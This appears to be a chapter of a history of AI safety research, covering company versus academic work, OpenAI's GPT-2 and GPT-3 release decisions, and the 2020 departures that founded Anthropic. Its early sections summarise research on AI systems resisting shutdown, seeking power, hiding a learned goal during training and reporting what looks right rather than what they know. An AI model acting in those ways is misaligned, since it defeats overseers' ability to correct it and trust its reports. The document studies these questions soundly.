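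Strauss and colleagues found that by 2025 only the universities were still paying attention to ethics and bias. But just 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies' dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when people use the models, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice. These problems are hard to study from outside because the companies keep the records of that use.

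### What outsiders discovered

Some of the best-known ideas in alignment came from outside the two companies. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues at Berkeley described a game in which a person and a robot are both scored on how well they achieve a goal that only the person knows. This gives the robot a reason to learn from the person and the person a reason to teach it. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field, devotes a section to the idea.

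The same group's *The Off-Switch Game* applied this to shutdown. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets the owner decide, and the owner stops only bad plans, the average rises to 6. The robot therefore does best by leaving the off switch alone, though it has less reason to do so as it becomes surer of the goal or as the owner makes more mistakes. The Berkeley work gave the agent a reason to accept shutdown, while DeepMind's work on interruptions with Armstrong in the same year aimed to keep shutdowns from distorting what an agent learns.

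*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, presents an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The algorithm treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, examined what would happen if training produced a model that pursued its own goal. Such a model might behave well during training so that nobody changes that goal. The paper influenced later research on deception, and DeepMind's work on goal misgeneralisation tested a related failure in real systems.

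In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, first released in 2019, Turner and colleagues proved that in many simple environments, most possible goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. The theorems describe optimal agents, so they do not show that trained models will behave this way.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded in 2021, published a report that year on eliciting latent knowledge. In its example, an AI guards a diamond, and a thief can fool the cameras watching it. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, but it may learn to tell people what they would believe if they reward it for answers that look right on camera. The report looks for a training method that would reliably produce the honest answer, and describes a way each proposal could fail. The OpenAI study of critiques, published the next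 year, found a milder gap between what real models could detect and what they told people. The models were better at detecting flaws than at explaining them.

Academics also led much of the work on robustness. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon, and separately Aditi Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Percy Liang at Stanford, found ways to prove that no small change to an image, up to a given size, could alter a network's answer. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues later extended such guarantees to much larger networks by adding random noise to an image many times and taking the network's most common answer. Steinhardt pointed out that some of DeepMind's papers on the subject followed up on Wong's.

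### Did companies lead on experiments and outsiders on ideas?

This could suggest that the companies led on research that needed large models and paid labellers, while outsiders led on concepts. The claim about large models fits the years after 2019 well. InstructGPT needed GPT-3 and a team of paid labellers, and the weak-to-strong experiments required access to train GPT-4. No university could have done either, because OpenAI did not release these models.

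Access to large models and computing power explains less of the companies' earlier work. The 2017 experiment on human preferences needed little labour or computing. Researchers' salaries and failed attempts would have added much more to the cost, but a well-funded university group could have run it. DeepMind's gridworlds were tiny, and the Circuits articles studied an image classifier that was small by the standards of 2020. Delaney and colleagues noted that improving interpretability methods doesn't require the largest models, and thought the subject might suit universities particularly well. In those years, the companies' advantage was mainly that they had people who wanted to do this research and were willing to pay them for it.

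In 2018, OpenAI researchers proposed debate and iterated amplification, and DeepMind researchers proposed recursive reward modelling. These ideas shaped research on how people might supervise an AI more capable than themselves. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists the study of causal incentives among representative work on foundations. Researchers in this area study what a system's training encourages it to do in practice. DeepMind researchers developed much of the theory with colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere.

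Outside researchers contributed more of the early theory about why an AI might resist correction or pursue the wrong goal, while the companies contributed more ideas about supervision. Both groups then studied how AI systems learn the wrong goals. Outside researchers described the danger in 2019, a mostly academic team demonstrated a version of it in the video game CoinRun, and DeepMind then found an example in a large language model.

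### Joint papers and people who moved

The two groups also overlap. Orseau of DeepMind wrote the paper on interruptions with Armstrong and later joined the CoinRun team. Oxford researchers and an OpenAI colleague wrote TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. In the conference count, which runs to 2026, Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers but led only 42 of them, while OpenAI appears on 74.

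The studies use incompatible rules to assign credit for joint papers, and none of the rules shows who had the idea or did the work. Suppose an OpenAI researcher is first author of a paper with three people from CHAI. Riedel and Deibel would give OpenAI half the credit, because they divide it equally between organisations. Strauss and colleagues would give it a quarter, because they divide it equally between authors. Delaney and colleagues would count it as an OpenAI paper.

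Researchers also moved often between the companies and outside institutions. Shah, who co-wrote the power-seeking paper, had been a doctoral student at Berkeley before he joined DeepMind. Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and Anca Dragan, one of the Berkeley professors behind the off-switch game, both later worked at DeepMind. Allan Dafoe, who led research on AI governance at Oxford, moved to DeepMind in 2021. Kirchner joined OpenAI after his study of the field and worked on the weak-to-strong paper. Christiano left OpenAI, so ARC's report came from outside the companies, but it continued work on questions he had studied there.

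If a company hires someone who would have written a similar paper at a university, its publication record improves but the field gains little. Access to the company's large models can still make the hire useful to the field. Shah could probably have developed the idea of goal misgeneralisation at Berkeley, but he could not have tested it on Gopher there.

The two groups also shared a funder, Open Philanthropy. It gave OpenAI $30 million, and 120 papers in the conference count acknowledge its support, more than ten times as many as for any other charitable funder. Outside research is therefore harder to treat as an independent comparison, because the same funder helped decide which questions researchers on both sides could pursue.

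These counts also leave out unpublished work, so they probably understate the companies' output. Delaney and colleagues suggested that companies may withhold safety research because it would help competitors, because it would show attackers how to defeat a safeguard, or because writing a paper takes time. Outside the companies, MIRI also stopped publishing most of its research by default, and Riedel and Deibel found no formal MIRI papers for 2020 except ones that had already circulated for years. In December 2020 MIRI said that the main research programme it had begun in 2017, much of it secret, had been a disappointment.

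### When a safety score measures general ability

The number of papers is weak evidence of whether they made AI safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common measures of safety capture anything separate from general ability. The title refers to presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then calculated one capability score for each model, using the combination of tests that best separated the models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the test scores. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety measure, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. Identical rankings would give a correlation of 100%, and unrelated ones about 0%.

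For alignment, they used two popular measures of which answers people prefer. MT-Bench, in which a language model judges 80 conversations, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. For Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two anonymous models, the correlation was 62.1%. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these alignment measures behaved much like additional capability tests. Scores on both alignment measures also rose with the computing power used for training.

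This is a problem for the companies because improving human feedback was the largest category in their published research, and people's preferences are the usual evidence that it works. A company could train a larger model, see users prefer it, and report an improvement in alignment. The result does not fully account for the preference for InstructGPT, which people also preferred to GPT-3 models of the same size, though largely because it followed instructions better, including harmful ones.

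Academics and independent researchers have the same problem when they design safety tests. A university group may think it has measured honesty or ethical judgement when its scores mostly reflect model size. Ren and colleagues found that intuitive arguments predicted poorly which tests would be separate from capability, and recommended that anyone who publishes a new safety test report its correlation with capability. Theoretical work avoids this problem only because it usually has no test scores.

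Ren and colleagues argued that safety research should concentrate on improvements that greater capability would not bring anyway. As examples, they cited some methods from robustness research, an area where universities were strong. The argument also favoured the field of one co-author, Hendrycks, who had worked on robustness for years. A property can still be important when it correlates strongly with capability. If more capable models usually follow instructions better, researchers still need to know when they will not, and they are unlikely to learn this from an average score across everyday conversations.

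## GPT-2 and the GPT-3 API: OpenAI's release decisions of 2019 and 2020

Before 2019, OpenAI's safety and policy staff had influenced the field mostly through research. In February 2019 they helped decide whether to publish a finished model, GPT-2, and OpenAI withheld most of it. In 2020 OpenAI faced the same choice with GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large, and began selling access to it. OpenAI cited misuse as a reason for caution both times, but in 2020 it also needed the money.

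### Withholding GPT-2

GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt in passable prose for about a page, though it usually needed a few tries and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. Researchers often published such models in full by putting the parameters online, which lets anyone keep, run and alter a copy. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would publish only a much smaller version and withhold the full model, the training data and the training code.

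OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It said it was not sure the decision was right and called it an experiment. It knew that other groups could build a similar model, and hoped to allow time for a debate about what AI companies should publish. It set no timetable for releasing the rest, but promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

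The seven people credited with the announcement included Clark and Brundage from the policy team, Dario Amodei, and Alec Radford, who had led the work on the model. OpenAI's documents do not record who made the final decision or describe any rule that would have allowed policy staff to block a release.

In May, OpenAI published a second version and called the method staged release. It would publish a family of models gradually, so that people could study each one before the next came out.

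| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not tested |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The policy team led the research accompanying these releases and reported it in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI also shared the larger models with four universities and institutes under legal agreements that took a lot of negotiating.

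### What OpenAI learned in nine months

The credibility scores come from a survey by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain. They gave each model the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. One reader complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but none of the readers said they thought a machine had written their story.

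OpenAI treated the small gap between the August version's score of 6.72 and the full model's 6.91 as a reason to release the full model. But the full model scored 0.84 points above the May version. This shows a weakness of staged release, because if a company compares each model only with the last one it published, every step can look small while the total increase grows.

Detecting GPT-2's text was hard. A simple detector, shown equal numbers of human and machine texts, was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. A better one reached about 95% for the largest. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose 10,000 posts out of a million are machine-written. A detector that is right 95% of the time catches 9,500 of them but also flags 49,500 posts by people, so about five out of six flagged posts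 are human-written. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time flags only 990 posts by people.

OpenAI found little sign of misuse. Its staff watched forums where people had organised disinformation and harassment, and found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no working tools. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted this talk, which had declined by mid-May. They warned that they could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals. When researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing, it produced consistent propaganda for four ideologies, which showed that misuse was possible.

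It is hard to say whether withholding the model prevented any harm. For most of the nine months, outsiders had only the smaller versions, so the monitoring could not show what they would have done with the largest. GPT-2 may also have been of little use to spammers, who would still have had to check its output by hand.

### Students copy the model

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, explained in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* how he had trained his own version. It took about 200 hours of his time and €600–800, plus free computing power from a Google research programme. He planned to publish it on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to other researchers, he decided against it.

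Two master's students at Brown University did publish their copy of GPT-2, in August 2019. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the computing, which Google again provided, at about $50,000. The students had never worked on language models before. They argued that so many people could copy GPT-2 that withholding it gave little protection, and that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. They also published a reconstruction of OpenAI's training data. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month.

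OpenAI held back its largest model for nine months, but the public had a comparable one after about six months. The delay did persuade Leahy, and other groups adopted staged release. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington used a similar approach for GROVER, a model that wrote fake news so that researchers could study how to detect it. The policy team succeeded if judged by whether outsiders used its work.

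The method works only if the unreleased model stays secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report, gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2022, someone leaked the model 12 days after its makers began offering access through their own servers, before they had published it.

### Was it a publicity stunt?

Many academics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some accused it of doing so to get attention. The Gradient, an AI magazine, published an open letter asking for the full model. EFF, a digital rights group, thought OpenAI could have handled the announcement much better, but did not say whether it should have released the model. OpenAI had given selected news outlets a demonstration while most researchers had only the small version.

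OpenAI deliberately led its publicity with the model's risks. On the day of the announcement, Clark told 80,000 Hours that this was like a lawnmower maker leading with the news that its mower leaks a little oil. He knew that journalists thought the risks of AI got too little coverage, and hoped this approach would start a better discussion. Brundage said that other researchers had withheld models before, but that OpenAI had openly given misuse as its reason. Askell said the company was trying to be honest about its intentions.

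Press coverage of GPT-2 went further than OpenAI intended. OpenAI's representatives said they were mostly concerned about text generators in general, but many outlets ran headlines saying that GPT-2 itself was too dangerous to release. The Next Web blamed an email to journalists that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such systems.

OpenAI wanted publicity and said so, but the charge that it invented the danger to get attention is weak, because a stunt would not have needed nine months of research with outside partners. Headlines about a dangerously good text generator still advertised the company, whatever its staff intended.

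Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that OpenAI later criticized its own "outsized caution" over GPT-2, attributing it to a belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. Brundage replied that this belief had played no part and that OpenAI had released the model in stages.

Documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account. The February announcement is about spam and fake news, and on the same day Brundage told 80,000 Hours that the evidence increasingly pointed to gradual progress. But his description of the release is a little generous, because OpenAI did not announce the stages until May. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) discusses an essay in which Clark looked back on the decision and compared it to a trader being right about what will happen but wrong about when.

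### The safety researchers who built bigger models

While the policy team was studying GPT-2, Amodei was pushing for a much larger model. Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), traces his interest in language models to his safety research. He wanted to use human feedback to train a model that people could talk to about their values. Radford's first GPT was too weak for this, so Amodei and other safety researchers joined Radford in training larger models, up to GPT-2.

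Amodei's teams also studied scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as it gets more parameters, data and computing power. The improvement was regular enough that Amodei came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest route to AGI. According to Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should therefore build them as fast as possible but not release them immediately, which would put it ahead of less careful competitors and give it time to make the models safe.

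Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Some colleagues doubted that it would work, and others wanted to increase the size more gradually, which they thought would be more predictable. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever supported him, and OpenAI soon promoted him to vice president of research.

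*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., May 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Amodei co-wrote the paper, as did policy staff such as Clark and Askell, and Daniel Ziegler and Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on learning from human preferences. It reported that people had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones, which was the danger OpenAI had warned about with GPT-2. The paper had a section on misuse, but it also explained how OpenAI had built the model.

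The main defence of this work is that someone else would have built such a model anyway. Brown and colleagues list other groups' models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, so the field was already moving towards larger models. Safety researchers also needed a strong model for projects such as InstructGPT.

Critics in the AI safety community answer that GPT-3 did far more to encourage competitors than OpenAI's caution did to restrain them. Hao reports that GPT-3 convinced DeepMind to put more resources into large language models, and that researchers at Google and Meta asked their employers to do the same. Leaders at those two companies held back until ChatGPT was released, which suggests that a rival to GPT-3 was not about to appear. Hao concludes that no other company in Silicon Valley would have spent so heavily on scaling at that time.

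The largest models in Brown and colleagues' list grew about elevenfold in a year, from 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to 17 billion in early 2020. At that rate, a model of GPT-3's size would have appeared in early 2021, so GPT-3 perhaps brought models of that size forward by roughly nine months. This probably understates the effect, because GPT-2 had already contributed to the trend and each further tenfold increase costs much more than the last. By comparison, staged release kept a far weaker model from the public for about six months.

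The critics therefore have the stronger case, at least for the period up to 2020. Amodei's plan could have compensated for the speed-up if OpenAI had used its lead to wait. But he had more control over what the company trained than over when it sold the results, and OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 the month after the paper came out.

### Selling access to GPT-3

OpenAI opened its API to a limited group of customers on June 11, 2020. The names on the announcement were Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder, none of whom were on the safety or policy teams. Staff had quarrelled over which customers should test GPT-3, a dispute connected to the departures later that year.

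OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. The income would help pay for its research, including safety and policy work. GPT-3 was too large and expensive for most organisations to run themselves. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by cutting off a customer's access, which would not be possible after publication because a published model cannot be taken back.

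Customers needed OpenAI's approval before launching an application built on the API. Reviewers considered who would use it, how risky it was, how the customer planned to prevent misuse and how freely it let people generate text. Applications that wrote unlimited text on any subject were the easiest to misuse, but customers could make them safer by limiting the length of the output, filtering it or having a person check it. OpenAI said it would cut off anyone who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalisation or deliberate deception.

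In September 2020 Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, obtained an exclusive licence to use GPT-3 in its own products. OpenAI said this would not affect its API customers. The published review process covered applications built on the API, so outsiders could not tell what checks, if any, OpenAI could impose on Microsoft.

By March 2021, GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day for more than 300 applications, according to VentureBeat. That is about 50,000 words a second, so OpenAI's staff could read almost none of it and had to rely on advance review of applications, automatic filters and usage limits.

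On November 18, 2021, OpenAI ended the waiting list for the GPT-3 API, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately (OpenAI, 2021). The company attributed this to better safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions better. It still reviewed applications before they went live, and it published a list of banned content, such as hate speech, malware and political campaigning. It also banned adult content, because its system could not reliably tell harmful examples from acceptable ones.

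### What safety and policy staff could decide

Safety and policy staff influenced the GPT-2 decision more than the GPT-3 API decision. Policy staff helped write the announcement, led the research and recruited the partners, and OpenAI probably would not have made the same decision without them. The model still had little commercial value, so OpenAI lost little by being cautious. As far as the documents show, the staff's role was formally advisory, though Amodei was senior enough for his advice to have unusual influence.

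OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep GPT-3 on its own servers, and would probably have done so even without concerns about misuse. Safety and policy staff had more influence over the conditions of use. OpenAI could refuse a customer's application or shut it down, but it did not say which team had the final word. It also did not describe any power for safety and policy staff to stop the API itself or delay its opening to more customers. In December 2020, OpenAI put research, product and partnerships under Murati, who had led the launch of the API, and made safety a key part of the same job.

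### What the API gained and lost

Policy and safety staff, including Brundage and Leike, described the GPT-3 API's first two years in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). They had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3. They had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but the misuse often took forms they had not expected, such as customers promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

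Some of OpenAI's precautions addressed the wrong problem. For example, it had limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A trial with longer output showed that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. Staff came to think that short posts spreading or drawing attention to misleading material might be the greater danger. With an API, OpenAI could change the limit for everyone, which it could not have done with a published model.

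In its 2022 account, OpenAI also admitted mistakes. It had not filtered toxic material out of GPT-3's training data as thoroughly as it could have, because it had at first regarded the model as an internal research project. It had also been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy. The figure of "hundreds" is hard to interpret without knowing how many others got through. OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents, but the account contained none.

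Better evidence for releasing models through an API came later. OpenAI (2024) reported that it and Microsoft had found and cut off hackers working for several governments, who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. If OpenAI had published those models, the hackers could have run them on their own computers without anyone noticing.

Restricted access mainly hurt outside researchers, who could not examine GPT-3's internals and depended on OpenAI to use the model. Tens of thousands applied to the academic programme in 2020, but OpenAI started with a very small number and chose which subjects to favour. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the wider problem that restricting models to the few organisations that can afford to train them excludes most people from the most advanced technology.

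With the API, OpenAI also had to judge customers it depended on for income. Every refusal cost it business, and no outside body checked its decisions. Its control lasted only until people could get a similar model elsewhere. By 2024, as Willison noted, anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for about $20 or download a much larger one.

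## The departures from OpenAI in 2020 and 2021

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research and the executive who had pushed hardest to build GPT-3, resigned six months after the company began selling access to the model. Many of the people who had worked on safety, policy and larger models left with him, and together they founded Anthropic, a rival AI company. Christiano, who had led the work on learning from human preferences, left soon afterwards and set up the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Whether the departure of such senior people shows that safety staff cannot steer an AI company depends partly on why they left, and OpenAI and those who left still disagree about that.

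### Who left and who stayed

The fullest account comes from Kevin Roose, a journalist who interviewed more than 150 people for his book *The AGI Chronicles* and published part of the story in *The Atlantic* in September 2026. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* and 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026) summarise it in detail in Chinese.

In December 2020, Amodei announced at an all-staff video meeting that he and six colleagues were leaving OpenAI to start an organisation focused on safety. Other staff filled the chat with shocked emojis and wondered who would now train GPT-4. Clark typed "I love you all", and OpenAI then removed all seven from the meeting, closed their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops remotely.

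OpenAI was friendlier in public. On December 29 it announced that Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably focus more on research than on products. Altman said he looked forward to working with them for years to come. Amodei had told the staff, "We share the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence to benefit humanity."

OpenAI did not name the colleagues. Clark and Olah announced their own departures on Twitter, and commenters in the online forum discussion *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* identified many of the others, partly from LinkedIn profiles.

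| Person | Work at OpenAI | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | Anthropic |
| Daniela Amodei, his sister | Vice president of safety and policy | Anthropic |
| Jack Clark | Head of policy | Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | Led interpretability research | Anthropic |
| Tom Brown, Ben Mann | First two authors of the GPT-3 paper | Anthropic |
| Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan | Scaling laws | Anthropic |
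| Amanda Askell | Policy research, GPT-3 | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Led alignment research | ARC |

The departures were staggered. LinkedIn profiles suggested that Nicholas Joseph, another researcher, left in January 2021 and Askell in February. Not everyone who left that winter joined the Amodeis; Jacob Jackson went to work on his own project, same.energy.

About half the people in the table had worked mainly on making models larger. Anthropic therefore began with much of the team that had built GPT-3, as well as some of OpenAI's best-known safety and policy staff.

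Brundage stayed and continued to work on policy. Long Ouyang and Jeffrey Wu, who had worked with Christiano on training models from human feedback, also stayed. Leike arrived from DeepMind in January 2021 to lead the alignment team. Before commenters on the forum heard about Leike, one wondered what alignment research was left at OpenAI. Another thought the loss of Olah and Clark made it more likely that the company was increasing the risks from AI.

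### Disputes over money and safety

Many of the quarrels before the split concerned what OpenAI would do to raise money. The earliest began in 2017, when Musk, its main funder, was pulling back. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal* interviewed current and former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic for a 2026 article, which To Vima republished. They report that a policy adviser hired by Amodei gave a presentation on how OpenAI might help AI companies and governments coordinate. The presentation gave Brockman the idea of raising money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China. He said that selling to them would avoid destabilising the world order. Amodei thought the idea was close to treason and considered quitting.

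Five people who knew of the plan described it to Roose as an auction between governments. In 龙's summary, Brockman and Sutskever reasoned that governments would eventually seize such an important technology, so OpenAI might as well sell it and use the money. Amodei wrote to them in December 2017 that the plan would make an arms race worse, might lead to human rights abuses and would make OpenAI lose its moral legitimacy.

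OpenAI disputes this account. It told *The Atlantic* that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, the company called a similar description in the *New Yorker* "ridiculous". Nothing came of the idea. Roose links its end to Microsoft's investment, after which OpenAI no longer needed the money, though Amodei's objections may also have helped.

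Amodei and Altman also disagreed over the terms of Microsoft's $1 billion investment. OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with any safer project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Amodei thought this would most likely mean the other project acquiring OpenAI, so he wanted the contract to deny Microsoft any power to block a sale. He did not get this, and accounts differ on why. According to 龙, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused, and Amodei believed that Altman had either conceded the point to close the deal or never raised it. According to 量子位, Altman agreed to deal with the matter, then left it out of the negotiations and let Amodei think otherwise. Altman says he does not remember the dispute.

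In 2020 Amodei and Altman clashed over the private test of GPT-3. Amodei was worried about misuse and asked Altman for the list of approved customers. Altman sent him one, but Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. He suspected that executives had bypassed the usual review to get the product out faster. That year Altman also proposed giving early access to the rapper Kanye West, who had recently posted a video that appeared to show him urinating on a Grammy award. Clark objected, and West did not get access.

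By 2019 Amodei was pessimistic. 量子位 describes an email in which he told colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary, because commercial pressure would probably override it. He thought about moving to DeepMind, but Kaplan suggested that he start a company instead.

These disputes support the view that the split was about safety, but they do not show that Amodei opposed commerce in itself. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. He counted OpenAI among the "market companies", which expect to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A "public-good company" would research safety and deal with the wider dangers and opportunities of AGI. Hagey and Jin report that he thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. That mix still includes a substantial amount of business, so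 he needed another reason to think OpenAI could not get the balance right.

### Distrust of Altman

Amodei also left because he no longer believed what Altman told him. According to the *Journal*, this began soon after Musk left in early 2018. Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost confidence in Brockman and Sutskever. At Musk's request, Brockman and Sutskever had listed each employee's contributions, and between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff had then lost their jobs. Amodei thought this was needlessly cruel. He agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman did. Amodei then learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job.

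The worst confrontation came in early 2020, when Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. He said another senior executive had told him, so Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who said she knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having said that she had told him, and the Amodeis started shouting at him. The *New Yorker*'s account, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, is nearly the same but adds Altman's reply that he remembered accusing them only of "political behavior".

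Amodei had started writing down occasions when he thought Altman had misled him. That makes his account more detailed than the others, but someone who records another person's lies will tend to leave out the promises that person kept. Altman's memory of the Microsoft dispute doesn't help to check Amodei's account. The two published versions of the conference-room meeting agree on its outline, though they may rely on some of the same witnesses.

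Distrust also explains why the safety disputes became so hard to settle. Colleagues can compromise over a customer list if they believe each other about who is on it. Once Amodei doubted what Altman told him, even a cautious-sounding assurance from Altman did little to persuade him.

### Rivalry over power and credit

Some of the most bitter fights had little to do with safety. Brockman had been friends with Daniela Amodei since they worked together at the payments company Stripe, and he recruited her to OpenAI. They fell out after Radford's first GPT model showed how promising language models were. Brockman wanted to join the work, but Dario Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him out, and Daniela, who led the project with Radford, told Brockman he couldn't take part. When Altman asked her to find a compromise, she offered to resign as project leader. At a staff meeting, Dario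 listed the reasons for excluding Brockman, including that Radford did not want to work with him, which mortified Radford. Altman and Brockman gave in.

Amodei also felt that others got credit for his work. He complained that Altman played down his role, and was annoyed that Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast after contributing less to it than Amodei had. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei was angry to discover that it was for a meeting with former president Barack Obama to which nobody had invited him.

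In 2019 Amodei asked for promotion to vice president of research and got it. That November Altman told the board that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on".

Relations worsened again after a few months, and by March 2020 they were so bad that Altman asked the executives to review each other in writing. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic procedures to get her way. Altman, who had read the review beforehand, called it "tough but fair". She rebutted it point by point, and Brockman eventually offered to withdraw it. Hagey and Jin do not say which procedures he meant. If they included safety checks, the two sides may have been describing the same careful reviews, which can look like obstruction to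 someone waiting to launch a product.

Other colleagues found Dario Amodei difficult. His circle had private Slack channels and used safety jargon that outsiders could not follow. One former colleague told Roose that Amodei tended to present his preference as the morally right choice, so that anyone who disagreed seemed not to care about safety. Some executives suspected him of using safety concerns to gain control of decisions.

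### The terms he asked for

During 2020 Amodei gave Altman conditions for staying. The most important was that the safety team should have the power to stop new products from launching. 量子位 adds that Amodei was to lead this team. According to 龙, Amodei expected Altman to refuse and hoped to push him towards a compromise. The *Journal* reports that when Altman came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei also demanded to report directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman.

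The explanations are hard to separate because the same demands fit all of them. A safety veto would have protected the public from a reckless launch, but it would also have protected Amodei from an executive whose word he doubted and given him power over his rivals' products. Only the demand about Brockman was plainly personal.

Amodei and his future co-founders had meanwhile been planning in a secret Slack channel called BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", meaning what a negotiator will do if talks fail. When Altman refused the conditions, they hired lawyers and negotiated what they called "the Divorce". The agreement let them take some internal research documents and recruit OpenAI staff for a few weeks, after which Anthropic would not poach anyone for a year. Each side also promised not to criticise the other in public, so the warm public statements of December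 2020 are poor evidence of how either side felt.

Both sides have reasons to slant their later statements. Anthropic presents itself as a safer alternative to its rivals, so the story of a principled departure helps it win customers and staff. OpenAI's people have as much to gain from describing the Amodeis as hungry for power, as some of them did to Roose. Documents from before the split are more useful. The 2017 and 2019 emails show Amodei worrying about safety and commercial pressure before he had a company to promote, and Altman's 2019 message to the board shows how much rank and publicity mattered to him.

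The most plausible reading is that safety concerns were the reason for wanting more control, and distrust and rivalry made it impossible to share that control. If Altman and Amodei had trusted each other, they might have agreed on something less than a veto. But Amodei had made the same complaint in writing three years before he left, which would be odd if safety had been only an excuse.

Christiano started his own organisation instead of joining Anthropic, and its first work was on a theoretical problem, how to get an AI to report what it knows. This suggests he wanted to do a different kind of research, so his departure is much weaker evidence of a failure to influence OpenAI than the departures to Anthropic are.

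### What the departures say about influence from within

The pessimistic argument has four premises:

- Amodei had about as much influence inside OpenAI as any safety-minded employee could hope for.
- He used it to try to make the company more careful.
- He failed, and he left because he had failed.
- If a vice president could not do it, less senior staff could not do it either.

If all four are true, safety staff have little influence over the companies that employ them.

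Amodei was a senior leader at OpenAI, which credited him with setting the direction of its research together with Sutskever. He also had an unusual connection to the board, because Karnofsky, by then his brother-in-law, sat on it. But his influence depended on his colleagues too, and by 2020 he had alienated several he needed to persuade. Someone in the same job who was on better terms with them might have achieved more.

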